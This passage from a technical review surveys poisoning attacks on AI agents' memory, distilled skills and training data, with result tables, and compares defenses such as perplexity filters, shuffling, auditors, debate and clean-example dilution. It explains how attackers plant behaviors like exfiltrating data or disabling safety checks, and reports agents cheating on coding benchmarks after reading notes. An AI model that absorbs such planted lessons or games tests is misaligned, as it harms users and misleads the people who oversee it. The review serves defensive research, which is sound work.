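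These rates describe what an agent does once a note is in its context. Liang and colleagues loaded the notes automatically, so the notes did not have to rank high enough in a search to be retrieved, and they designed the later tasks to expose the problem. An agent in ordinary use would meet such mismatches less often.

Similar errors appear in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a note that recommends a flame or oven for change-of-state tasks, although many of those tasks call for cooling. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a concrete procedure from a task that looked similar to its own but had the opposite goal. The agent copied the procedure step by step and scored −100, while an agent with no memory solved the same task.

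### OEP: adding a warning

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) turned this weakness into an attack called Obsessive Experience Poisoning (*OEP*). The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory affects other sessions. The attacker can't edit that memory directly, but submits cases that each contain a problem, a solution and a warning about what goes wrong if the agent doesn't follow the intended method.

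On paper, the problem and solution have to meet two conditions:

A correct example that teaches the wrong lesson meets two conditions. The first is local correctness, which means the solution is right for its own problem. The second is non-transferability, which means the method's average success rate on ordinary tasks is below a threshold ε.

Here ε is a low threshold that the attacker chooses. If ε were 0.1, a method that works only for one unusual kind of problem would qualify, but the multiplication shortcut would not, because its success rate on two-digit numbers is 0.5.

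The warning describes a severe but plausible disaster. When the agent reflects on several such cases, it tends to write a rule that would prevent the disaster in every situation. In one published example, stories about trips ruined by storms led an agent to write that it must check the forecast before any travel booking. It later did so before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. In a medical example, the agent's rule was to prioritize the most dangerous condition. It then diagnosed dengue fever where the correct answer was chikungunya, partly because dengue is more often fatal.

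Wang and colleagues submitted ten cases per subject, then tested the agents on 350 GSM8K mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tasks that require tools. The middle column below is for agents that had learned from ordinary experience.

| Agent and task | No memory | Ordinary memory | After OEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96.00% | 98.86% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.71% | 93.14% | 69.43% |
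| GPT-5.4, tool tasks | 98.25% | 100% | 96.49% |
| GPT-5.4, steps per tool task | 1.16 | 1.31 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 82.57% | 91.43% | 40.29% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.29% | 87.14% | 42.86% |
| GPT-4o, tool tasks | 93.86% | 98.25% | 86.84% |
| GPT-4o, steps per tool task | 1.11 | 1.18 | 2.87 |

Ordinary memory raised GPT-5.4's score by less than three points on any subject, so a bad rule could lower scores far more than good rules raised them. On tool tasks, the agent still reached the right result almost every time, but it took more than twice as many steps and used nearly twice as many tokens. A user might notice only that the service was slower, while the operator would pay for the extra work.

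The attack had little effect when attack cases made up a small share of the batch the agent read when it reflected, and was strongest when they made up all of it. Once the rule was in memory, it lasted, and on tool tasks with GPT-4o the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 harmless queries.

### Do the examples or the warnings do the damage?

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with parts of each case removed. For mathematics and medicine, attack success is the share of all test questions that the agent answers wrongly only because of the attack. For tool tasks, it is the share of tasks where the agent takes unnecessary steps.

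| What each case contains | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.86% | 5.26% | 7.02% |
| Problem and solution | 14.57% | 10.29% | 17.54% |
| Problem, solution and warning | 59.14% | 52.00% | 71.93% |

Adding the solution raised the rate by 5 to 11 points, and adding the warning raised it by another 42 to 54. The comparison didn't test the warnings without the solutions, so it can't show whether the warnings need correct examples to work or would do nearly as well alone.

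The examples also may not all have been correct. Of the ten cases for each subject, eight described a standard or poor method leading to a bad outcome, and only two showed the unusual method succeeding. In one published medical case, the solution gives the wrong diagnosis, Crohn disease, and the warning then corrects it to ulcerative colitis. Such a case can be accurate as a whole, but not every step in it is true. The storm stories also report disasters that the attacker made up.

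The instructions for reflection probably helped the attack too. They told the agent to act as a safety analyst, read the cases as "incident records" and write down the most important principle for avoiding similar failures. That wording encourages a single, sweeping rule. Asking the agent to state where the rule stops applying might have produced a narrower rule.

The attack can work even if the agent doesn't write a rule. When GPT-4o received the same cases without summarizing them, the attack success rate was still 47.14% on mathematics, 34.29% on medicine and 64.91% on tool tasks. Reflection raised these rates by 7 to 18 percentage points.

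In the software tests in *The Memory Trap*, by contrast, full transcripts of the earlier sessions raised the rate of bad edits for only one of the five Claude models, while the models' own notes raised it for all five. A transcript still shows why each old test was wrong, a detail that a short note can easily leave out. OEP's cases include their own warnings, which may explain why they mislead an agent even in full.

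There is good evidence that alarming stories can lead agents to write bad rules, at least under these instructions. *OEP* is weaker evidence that correct solutions alone have this effect. The honest test repairs are better evidence of that, since nobody added a warning or a false claim to them.

### Are abler agents more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be easier to mislead, because they follow instructions more closely and reflect more thoroughly. Of the five models they compared, GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to mislead, with an attack success rate of 30.57% on mathematics. The other four had rates between 53.14% and 60.29%, and their order varied by subject. The evidence for this conclusion therefore comes mainly from one small model, which also wrote the intended rule less often than GPT-4o (55.71% against 77.43%).

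The GPT-5.4 results do not settle the question. The model's accuracy fell by 70 points in mathematics, compared with 51 to 54 for GPT-4o, but by 24 points in medicine, compared with 41 to 44 for GPT-4o. The two models also ran in different agent frameworks, GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw and GPT-4o in two simpler ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to the model's ability and the medicine result to OpenClaw's safety measures. Either explanation could be right, but testing them would require changing the model and the framework separately.

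The results from Liang and colleagues are also mixed. With notes about skipping confirmation, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 80% for Sonnet 4.6 to 16% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5, the strongest of the three. But notes about repairing tests affected Opus 4.8 more than Sonnet 4.6. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, these notes raised the cheating rate by 4 points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points for Opus 4.8, from 29% to 74%.

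Fable 5's rate on that benchmark went from 18% to 19% overall, but from 22% to 34% among the runs it finished. A model can thus resist a wrong lesson about permission but readily learn one about tests. General ability is a weak predictor of which lessons an agent will misapply.

### Harmless experiences that add up

In the multiplication example, the three correct solutions mislead because they all leave out the same kind of problem. Adding a solution for 78 × 11 would show where the shortcut fails. An agent's memory can have a similar gap, even if every record in it is correct.

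In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

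The likely reason is that records of harmless work show how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. Retrieving more records at a time made the agents less safe. Longer prompts were not the cause, because padding the instructions to the same length left GPT-4o at 38% on BrowserART, while real records raised it to 51%.

Some of the rise reflects greater competence. In a minority of the newly unsafe cases, the records had only helped an agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a request it would otherwise have failed. This accounted for 5.0% of these cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART, but 38.9% for Claude on household tasks. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

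Yan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (August 2026) that an attacker can cause this kind of effect on purpose. They called for assessing the combined effect of an agent's experiences instead of auditing them one at a time.

An attacker might not need to add a record. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that form their memory from authentic, successful experiences, but with someone changing which experiences they keep, the order in which they process them, or the range of contexts the experiences come from. Removing the solution for 78 × 11 from a store would be an attack through selection. In tests covering six recent models, all three kinds of change could lead the agents to behave badly.

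Pan and colleagues counted only questions that the agent had answered correctly both without memory and with a clean memory, so the failures were not ordinary mistakes. But they made the changes themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could control what a real agent keeps in memory.

### Steering by association

Text can also steer a model toward an answer even if it contains no worked solution or stated rule. In *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining*, Ye, Chavan and colleagues (2026) generated ordinary-looking paragraphs that link the subject of a question to a chosen answer through one or two related ideas. For example, a paragraph might connect the Dalai Lama with philosophers to steer a model toward the wrong answer "Lover of Wisdom" on a question about the title "Dalai Lama". Human readers identified the chosen answer only 4% of the time.

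This attack changes the model's weights. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on the paragraphs and then asked it the questions without showing it the paragraphs. They used only questions that the model already answered inconsistently, and chose its second most common answer to each as the target.

After training, the model gave the target answer to 30.0% of the questions. Training on similar questions without linking paragraphs produced 25.3%, so the links may account for about five percentage points. The main comparison has no figure for the untrained model, and on questions where the model's answers vary, asking again would sometimes produce the target answer anyway. The result shows a modest effect on a small model whose answers already varied. It doesn't show that such paragraphs would work in a prompt, or on a model that answers consistently.

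### What a truth check misses

A reviewer who checked the three multiplications would approve them all. To find the problem, the reviewer would have to try the method on other numbers, such as 78. This is harder than checking an answer, because it requires some idea of the tasks the agent will face later. In the tests of OEP, the attack still succeeded on 40.29% of mathematics questions when a language model screened inputs and memories for harmful content and faulty logic (see "Inspecting, diluting and outvoting bad examples"). A signature would not help either, since it can prove that the agent wrote a rule but not that the rule is sound (see "Tracking where examples came from").

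Storing a method's limits with the method makes more sense than rejecting every method that has limits, which would throw away much of what an agent learns, including a good shortcut for 23 × 11. *STRATA* does something like this by linking a procedure to a warning about tasks with the opposite goal. The links raised the agent's ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed them by hand, and to 96.7 when a program placed them by rule. But the agent may not heed the warning, as the narrow notes in *The Memory Trap* show.

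An agent can also look for counterexamples before it writes a rule. When Wang and colleagues had the agent search for a wider range of cases first, OEP's success rate on mathematics fell from 59.14% to 37.43%, which still leaves more than a third of the questions affected.

Measuring the usefulness of one record at a time can miss harm that records do together. A developer therefore has to test the memory as a whole, including on tasks where the right response is to stop or refuse. Suppose an agent makes errors on 10% of tasks with neither of two records in memory, and on 60% with either one or both. Removing just one leaves the error rate at 60%, so each record has a measured usefulness of zero. The developer sees the harm only by removing both, which lowers the error rate to 10%.

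## When traces become skills or training data

An agent that retrieves three traces for each task doesn't use the others in its store. Some systems therefore have a language model distill a whole batch of traces into a skill, a lasting instruction file that the agent loads for a type of task. Suppose the office agent from the earlier example has saved 30 traces of monthly sales reports. With a skill, it follows one page of instructions drawn from all 30 without reading the traces, whereas retrieval would have it copy the few that best match this month's request.

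SkillClaw and Trace2Skill are two systems of this kind. SkillClaw collects sessions from many users, and a language model compares the sessions for each skill with the current version of that skill. The model can revise the skill, create a new one or change nothing, and SkillClaw sends any change to every user. Trace2Skill uses separate models to look for reusable solutions in successful traces and missing guidance in failed ones. It then merges the lessons in several stages.

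A bad trace in a retrieval store only has to resemble the new task to be retrieved. A habit also has to look useful, for its own task and for others, to get into a skill. For example, a trace that skips the check for duplicate rows may be the best match for this month's sales report, but a model writing a skill from that trace and 29 others that include the check will probably treat the omission as a mistake. If the habit gets into the skill anyway, it does more harm than a retrieved trace would, because the agent then follows it as an instruction on every sales report.

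### Inclusion, attribution and realization

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called PoisonedEvolution. The attacker is an ordinary contributor who can read the current skill and add a few traces to the pool, but can't edit the skill, see other people's traces or read the skill builder's prompt.

The attack has to meet three conditions. Inclusion means the attacker's traces pass the system's filters and reach the model that writes the skill. Attribution means this model attributes a success to the habit, or a failure to its absence, and treats the habit as a lesson for other tasks. Realization means the habit is still in the finished skill after summarizing and merging. In the sales example, inclusion fails if a filter discards the traces, attribution fails if the model treats the missing check as one person's oversight, and realization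 fails if a later merge drops the line about skipping the check.

Attribution, in which the traces credit a behavior for the task's success, has no counterpart in retrieval. To test its importance, Chen, Jiang and colleagues varied how the traces presented the same behavior. The behavior entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it appeared at a single point in otherwise clean evidence, in 11 when it was split across several traces, and in all 25 when the traces presented it as the reason the task succeeded. BadChain's false step is similarly presented as a reason for the wrong answer.

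Repetition mattered just as much. With one attacker trace in a batch of 30, the behavior entered the skill in 5 of 25 trials. With two traces it entered in 21, and with three in all 25. Three traces in a batch of 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, while one in 100 failed in all five. A filter that discards one-off events would therefore stop most lone traces, but a skill builder can't discard repeated patterns, because those are what it is looking for. (A pilot check on whether independent users support a pattern appears in "Tracking where examples came from".)

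### How often the behavior entered the skill

The main tests used a spreadsheet skill and batches of 30 traces, three of them from the attacker. The target behavior entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw and 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill.

| Target behavior | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Send data to an outside address | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Delete source files after finishing | 92.7% | 82.7% |
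| Install software from a different source | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Switch off safety checks | 97.3% | 18.7% |
| All four | 91.0% | 61.5% |

The last behavior was the easiest to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. Trace2Skill received the attacker's traces as failures, and its models looked for a missing step that could explain them. Switching off a check rarely looks like such a step. Success also depended on which model wrote the skill. In SkillClaw, GPT-5.4 wrote the behavior into 70 of 100 skills, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3.5 model tested did so every time.

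These rates describe the text of the skills. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did not run an agent with the poisoned skills to see whether it carried out the behavior, and a bad instruction in a file doesn't always lead to harm. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which all 21 tested configurations wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in new sessions.

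The researchers also switched off two optional parts of SkillClaw, one that judges the quality of sessions and one that verifies a new skill before release. Either might have stopped some attacks, although neither checks who supplied the evidence. For safety, the researchers used harmless stand-ins, such as deleting a temporary test folder instead of a user's files. A model may be more likely to recommend deleting a temporary folder than a user's files, so the rates for real attacks could be lower.

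A later paper, *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), got much less consistent results. It first tried PoisonedEvolution nine times each on Trace2Skill and another system, AutoSkill. None of the 18 attempts produced a skill with the complete target behavior, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine made on it. In the main experiment, which measured later errors, the attack's success ranged from 7% to 94% depending on the task and system. The 94% came from Trace2Skill, and the paper does not explain how this fits with the nine rejections. At the least, the 91.0% from SkillClaw is a poor guide to other tasks and systems.

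Zhang and colleagues also propose an attack in which every trace is a real, verified success. The attacker chooses which successes the system learns from and attaches notes that credit them to a target behavior. That behavior is right for those tasks but wrong for others, much like the multiplication shortcut in the last section. The abstract gives a success rate of 95.71%, the highest of six results, and the lowest is 17.86%.

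The notes seem to cause most of the drop in accuracy. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut AutoSkill's accuracy from 94% to 24%. With the same kind of successes but no notes, accuracy was 96%. On a second language task, accuracy without the notes was also higher than with no attack, but on a programming task it was still about eight points lower than with no attack. The warnings in OEP had a similar effect.

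### Poisoning a skill with ordinary requests

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studies an attacker who can only send requests to an agent and read its replies. The agent writes every trace itself, and the attacker can't see or edit the traces or the skill. The attacker wants the skill to make the agent do something extra when it meets a trigger, here a certain phrase or worksheet.

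This attacker has less access than the one in PoisonedEvolution, but the study measures more. It tested the agent on new tasks that did not mention the planted rule, and counted a success only if the agent both solved a triggered task and took the exact extra action. With an open-weight Qwen model, the success rate averaged over three kinds of task was 45.6% for the SkillOpt system and 51.1% for Trace2Skill. Writing the rule directly into the skill gave 51.7%, so lacking that access lowered the success rate only a little.

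The success rates look modest mainly because the agent often failed the task itself. It solved 50.0% of triggered tasks with SkillOpt and 52.2% with Trace2Skill, and on nearly all of those it also took the extra action. With GPT-5.5, which solved more of the tasks, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time in both systems.

The figures are not directly comparable with PoisonedEvolution's 91.0%, which counts skills, not actions. In addition, half of the 40 traces in each batch of the main tests contained the trigger and the extra action, compared with 10% attacker traces in PoisonedEvolution. SkillOpt's average was 51.7% with this even mix, 39.4% with only five such traces, and 37.8% when all 40 contained them. The attacker benefits from some clean examples, as in BadChain.

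The extra action was harmless, such as writing a code into a spreadsheet cell. As with BadChain, the researchers put the trigger into the test tasks.

### From traces into the weights

A developer can also use traces as training data. The lesson is then stored in the model's weights instead of in a file that someone could read. Much of this data comes from strangers. *Thought-Transfer* lists public collections of worked reasoning, and the most popular had about 76,000 downloads a month.

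The attacker in that study publishes such a collection after altering the reasoning in a few examples. The questions stay the same and the final answers stay correct, so checking the answers doesn't reveal the change. In most tests, the researchers altered 10 of 1,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full set. They then asked the model about a different topic and counted the replies that showed the planted behavior.

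| Planted behavior | Subject of the altered examples | Subject of the later questions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend an invented textbook | Organic chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79.0% |
| Recommend a particular VPN service | Organic chemistry | Online privacy | 69.0% |
| Define a chemical concept too narrowly | Organic chemistry | The same concept | 43.0% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users | Organic chemistry | Online privacy | 22.0% |
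| Load the wrong software package | Many programming tasks | Collecting data from web pages | 98% |

The programming test used 200 altered examples out of 20,000, also 1%. The untrained model showed none of the first four behaviors. The trained models did not recommend the textbook or misstate the chemical concept when asked about other subjects.

The questions in the altered examples were about chemistry, but the planted reasoning included material about VPNs, so the model did read about privacy, the target topic, in training. A developer therefore can't judge a training example's influence from its question and answer alone. Reading the reasoning would help, but an automatic check performed poorly. When the researchers had a language model rate the examples for consistency, a threshold that discarded 14% of clean examples caught only 18% of those with smoothly blended alterations.

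The trained models also did better on three reasoning benchmarks than the model did before any training, by roughly 6 to 13 percentage points in the privacy tests. Given that baseline, the gain probably comes from the many good examples, but it might still make a developer pleased with the poisoned data. Varying the share of altered examples made little difference to the benchmark scores.

### Why poisoned reasoning may leave the answer alone

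The attack in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, mentioned earlier, mostly failed to change answers. Its training examples also had unaltered questions and correct answers, but partway through, the reasoning switched to a different problem, for instance from a product of whole numbers to a product of Fibonacci numbers. At the highest dose, with about 17% of the training data poisoned, 63.75% of the model's chains of thought ended on the wrong problem, but only 14.00% of its final answers did.

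One explanation is that the model notices the mistake and corrects it. But it openly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces, so this can't account for most of the gap. Another is that training taught the model to ignore the bad reasoning, because every poisoned example followed it with a correct answer. The model may also have learned to link the bad reasoning with the thinking section of its output, and to return to normal in the answer section.

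A further test supports the second explanation. The researchers added wrong answers to the training examples for one link between problems. Afterward, 84% of final answers to questions about that link were wrong in the intended way. The rate stayed at about 14% for the links that kept correct answers.

*Thought-Transfer* changed up to 79% of answers in its chemistry and privacy tests while keeping its training answers correct, probably because its planted content seldom conflicted with those answers. A model can mention a VPN while solving a chemistry problem correctly, and later recommend the same VPN while giving sound privacy advice. However, a product of whole numbers and a product of Fibonacci numbers are different problems, so the model has to abandon one of them.

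The success rates broadly follow this pattern. Recommendations, which can sit beside a correct answer, appeared in 69–79% of replies. False concepts, which conflict with what the model learned earlier, appeared in 22–43%, and answers to the wrong problem in 14%. The amount of poisoned data can't explain this order, because the attack with the lowest rate used by far the most. The wrong software package is an exception, with a 98% success rate even though it conflicts with a well-known correct name. Its name differed from the correct one by one character and appeared in a predictable line of code, which may have made it easy to learn.

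The studies also used different models, training methods and measures, and nobody seems to have tested both kinds of planted content in one experiment. A chain of thought that wanders to another problem may do little harm, even if it sounds alarming. Developers may have more reason to look for passing recommendations, which may seem harmless but turn up in most later answers on their topic.

### Removing a lesson once the system has learned it

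Deleting a poisoned trace is enough only if the system hasn't yet used it to make anything else, such as a skill or training data. The more the system has derived from the trace, the more there is to find and remove.

| Where the lesson is | What to find | What to delete or retrain |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved trace | The planted trace and any later traces that copied it | Delete all of them |
| A written rule | The rule and the cases that led to it | Delete or narrow the rule, and remove the cases so that the agent doesn't write it again |
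| A skill | The skill, its copies, other skills written with its help, and traces of work that followed it | Restore an earlier version of the skill library, then rebuild from traces that the bad skill didn't influence |
| A trained model | The altered examples and every model trained on them | Retrain without those examples, starting from a version that never saw them |

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, measured what happens when a defender deletes only the traces. The system selected a harmful skill for 10 of 25 test tasks before the deletion and for 8 afterwards, so they report that 80% of the attacks persisted. The deletion didn't touch the skills, so the drop may be chance. The study counted a task as affected if the chosen skill failed a check by a pattern matcher and a language model. It did not run the skills on live services.

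A harmful lesson may also be harder to recognize once it is in a skill. In the same study, the language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned traces but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. Part of this drop may be because the 65 traces produced 264 skills, about four each, and some of those contained nothing harmful. But the skills' reassuring names and descriptions clearly hid some of the harmful content. When the researchers removed them from a sample and left only the content, the share flagged rose from 10.0% to 36.7%.

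A bad skill can also influence later skills. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, followed an agent whose library grew from 35 to 179 skills without any attacker. Its success rate on 50 tasks rose to 62.3% and then fell to 50.0%. Deleting the eight skills they identified as the source of the harm recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Deleting those eight and every skill written with them in view recovered 6.7 points. With three attempts per task, 1.7 points is only two or three attempts out of 150, so the exact split is uncertain.

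Shang and colleagues conclude that no later clean-up can restore the agent, and that a system should test skills before admitting them. The first conclusion holds for deleting selected skills, but restoring a saved copy of the whole library from its best round would bring back the skills it had then. This would lose any good lessons learned since, but it is still a strong reason to keep old versions. After an attack, the defender also needs to know when the poisoning began. Later traces may repeat the bad habit because the agent was following the poisoned skill, and if the system used them to rebuild, they would look like new evidence for the habit. Chen, Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility but tested only one round of learning.

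Adding harmless traces does not make it safe to leave a poisoned skill in place. In a retrieval store, new traces compete with a planted one, but they do not change a skill unless the builder rewrites it. In the query-only study, the attack still succeeded 42.2% to 46.7% of the time after up to five more rounds of learning from harmless traces.

Further training did little to remove the planted behavior from the models in *Thought-Transfer*. After training on an equal amount of clean data, the 14-billion-parameter model still showed it in 80% of replies, compared with 81% before. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor better solutions over worse ones, lowered the rate from 60% to 51% in a 3-billion-parameter model. It also lowered that model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 63.8% to 51.2%.

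Retraining from a clean version should work if the developer knows which examples to leave out. It also takes little computing time at this scale, since training the larger model on 1,000 examples took 3 hours and 20 minutes on four graphics processors. Finding the examples, or even learning that they exist, is harder. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that one success is enough to prove an attack, but proving a repair requires checking every place where the lesson could return. For a model, those checks must include the affected topic. A developer who tested the chemistry-trained model only on mathematics and physics would have seen better scores and no sign of the invented textbook.

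## Inspecting, diluting and outvoting bad examples

A defender who catches a poisoned demonstration while it is still text in a prompt doesn't have to rebuild a skill or retrain the model. The defenses in this section work on that text without changing the model's weights. Some look for the bad example or scramble it. Others add good examples around it, or have the model answer from each example separately and count the answers as votes.

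*Critical-CoT* compares four of them on GPT-OSS-20B against BadChain's demonstrations. In each cell, the first number is the share of triggered questions where the false step appeared, and the second is clean accuracy.

| Defense | GSM8K | CSQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% / 93.9% | 90.4% / 88.1% | 88.6% / 91.4% |
| ONION (removes odd words) | 64.8% / 87.9% | 64.6% / 86.5% | 63.8% / 82.3% |
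| Chain-of-Scrutiny (looks for contradictions) | 63.8% / 88.2% | 64.2% / 84.3% | 60.3% / 86.5% |
| Shuffling the steps | 32.6% / 68.7% | 38.2% / 75.3% | 34.6% / 50.3% |
| Shuffling the words | 2.2% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 46.3% | 5.6% / 20.6% |

The two checks leave most attacks working. The two kinds of shuffling stop more of them, but at a price few developers would pay.

### Looking for odd words

ONION, a 2021 filter, uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If deleting one word makes the rest much easier to predict, ONION removes that word as a likely trigger. An emoticon at the end of a problem about eggs stands out by this measure, but the phrase "in your opinion" doesn't because it is so common.

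ONION also does not flag the false step, since "39 × 2.1 = 81.9" looks like any other line of arithmetic. If it removes the trigger from every question in the prompt, some of the solutions still multiply by 2.1, with no sign of when to do so. A filter that finds every trigger could therefore leave a prompt that teaches the model to multiply by 2.1 on all questions.

The 22-point drop on GSM8K is a good result for ONION. When Ren and colleagues tested ONION against BadChain on the same benchmark, the share of responses containing the false step fell only from 86.28% to 84.69% with Llama 2 7B, and from 98.33% to 95.60% with Llama 3 8B. They also tried translating the text into another language and back, which should break up an unusual phrase. This did no better, with the false step still in 98.41% of Llama 3's responses. They suspect the model responds to the trigger's meaning, which survives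 translation.

Deleting words can also do harm. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, tested ONION on models with a backdoor in their weights. When the task was sorting questions by type and the triggers were rare tokens, ONION cut attack success from 99.19% to 7.74%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.20% to 71.80%. When the task was recognizing emotions in tweets, attack success rose from 30.59% to 42.76%. Mo and colleagues explain that ONION often deletes harmless words, leaving broken sentences that the model may misinterpret. In a word problem, deleting a "not" or a number can change the answer.

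### Why a coherent false step passes

Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model write out its reasoning, then look for contradictions between that reasoning and its final answer. This should catch the older kind of attack, which changes only the answer. BadChain adds a reasoning step that leads to the wrong answer, so there is no contradiction to find.

Chain-of-Scrutiny checks whether the answer in a worked solution follows from the steps, but not whether the steps follow from the problem. The second check would expose the false step in the chocolate problem, where nothing justifies multiplying by 2.1. In the toy example described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B's output did describe the rule as arbitrary. It still reported no contradiction, which was correct because the model had been asked only whether the answer followed from the steps.

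Asking the second question isn't a complete fix, because developers often use demonstrations to teach rules that no problem states. A shop might want every price rounded up, or a delivery charge added to every total. A reviewer can't distinguish these rules from planted ones by reading the prompt alone, and would need to know what the developer intended.

### Scrambling the demonstrations

Xiang and colleagues proposed both kinds of shuffling along with the attack. Shuffling the steps puts the lines of each worked solution in random order, so that the false step no longer leads into the wrong answer. Shuffling the words randomizes the word order across the whole solution.

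Shuffling the steps of a solution can still leave the false step in last place. With four steps, one of them false, this happens a quarter of the time. If the prompt contains four such solutions, the chance that at least one still ends with the false step is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. An attacker could also write the false operation into the same step as a correct one, and shuffling would not separate them. After shuffling, the false step still appeared in 37.7% of GPT-4's responses on GSM8K and 75.6% on the task of joining last letters.

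Shuffling the words worked far better on GPT-4, and on some tasks it did little harm to clean accuracy. On StrategyQA, it cut attack success from 99.1% to 0.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.0%. The reasoning steps in those demonstrations evidently helped the model little, since scrambling their words hardly lowered its accuracy. A developer in that position might do as well by leaving the steps out.

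The two papers disagree about how much word shuffling lowers clean accuracy. On CSQA, it took 3.8 points off GPT-4's accuracy, but in the table above it took 41.8 points off GPT-OSS-20B's. The tests used different models and possibly different methods. Xiang and colleagues scramble only the demonstrations, whereas *Critical-CoT* describes the defense as scrambling the model's responses as well. If its tests did that, they overstate how much the defense lowers accuracy.

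### Auditors and memory checks

A second language model can read what goes into an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues tested this against four older attacks and their own, OEP, which uses alarming but mostly accurate cases. They ran the tests on GSM8K with GPT-4o. A prompt filter screened user inputs for openly malicious content. An auditor screened inputs and memories for harmful content, unsafe patterns, factual inconsistencies and faulty logic. The table gives attack success.

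| Attack | No defense | Prompt filter | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 97.71% | 3.43% | 3.71% |
| MINJA | 68.86% | 65.43% | 14.86% |
| MemoryGraft | 52.57% | 50.57% | 5.43% |
| AgentPoison | 46.29% | 48.86% | 5.71% |
| OEP | 59.14% | 58.57% | 40.29% |

The filter stopped only the attack that contains instructions. The auditor did well against MINJA, MemoryGraft and AgentPoison, whose records contain something false or unsafe that it can detect. However, these attacks weren't designed to evade an auditor, and the comparison doesn't include how many sound memories the auditor rejected.

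The auditor helped against OEP by keeping the intended rule out of memory more often, reducing the rate at which the agent adopted it from 77.43% to 47.43%. Dividing attack success by that rate suggests that an adopted rule did no less harm with the auditor, misleading the agent about 85% of the time, compared with 76% without it. The SkillJack tests in the last section also suggest that auditors do better with raw material than with what an agent makes from it.

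Anomaly detection compares memories with one another. Wang and colleagues give A-MemGuard, a 2025 defense for agent memory, as an example. They expect such methods to catch the older attacks, but they did not test it. OEP would be hard for any such method to detect, because it works best when the attacker's cases fill the whole batch that the agent reflects on, leaving no normal cases for comparison.

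The most effective defense in the OEP experiments was a debate, in which independent agents question a proposed rule before it enters memory.

| OEP's success on | No defense | Search for counterexamples | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.14% | 37.43% | 28.86% |
| Medicine | 52.00% | 27.43% | 21.43% |
| Tool tasks | 71.93% | 46.49% | 30.70% |

Both methods check where a rule would fail, which the auditor did not do. Even so, the debate missed between a fifth and a third of the attacks, and every new rule requires several extra model calls.

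### Adding clean examples

Dilution leaves the suspect demonstrations in the prompt and adds good ones. Mo and colleagues used it in 2023 against models with poisoned weights, and Ren and colleagues adapted it to poisoned prompts in a defense called ICLShield. Ren's group argues on Bayesian grounds that each clean example should shift the model's preference toward the real task (see "Why models follow bad examples").

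ICLShield draws its examples from a pool that the defender trusts, and chooses half of them by similarity and half by confidence.

The ideal clean example would contain the trigger and still end with the right answer, since that directly contradicts the attacker's rule. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so ICLShield computes an embedding of the suspect demonstrations and picks the pool examples closest to it, on the assumption that the embedding captures some of the trigger's meaning. To choose by confidence, it gives the model the suspect demonstrations followed by a question from the pool, and keeps the examples whose correct answers get the highest probability.

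Against BadChain, the results depended heavily on the model and task:

| Model and task | False step, no defense | False step, ICLShield | Exact target, no defense | Exact target, ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 86.28% | 14.86% | 8.34% | 2.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 98.33% | 64.29% | 69.07% | 47.46% |
| Llama 2 7B, CSQA | 22.77% | 5.73% | 16.22% | 5.49% |
| Llama 3 8B, CSQA | 29.24% | 6.06% | 23.10% | 5.81% |

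The paper averages the two GSM8K results and reports a fall from 92.31% to 39.58%. This average hides the more important result that Llama 3, the better of the two models at arithmetic, still wrote the false step nearly two-thirds of the time. The BadChain results also omit clean accuracy, which sometimes fell sharply in the classification tests. On a set of news articles sorted by topic, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy fell from 69.10% to 51.90%.

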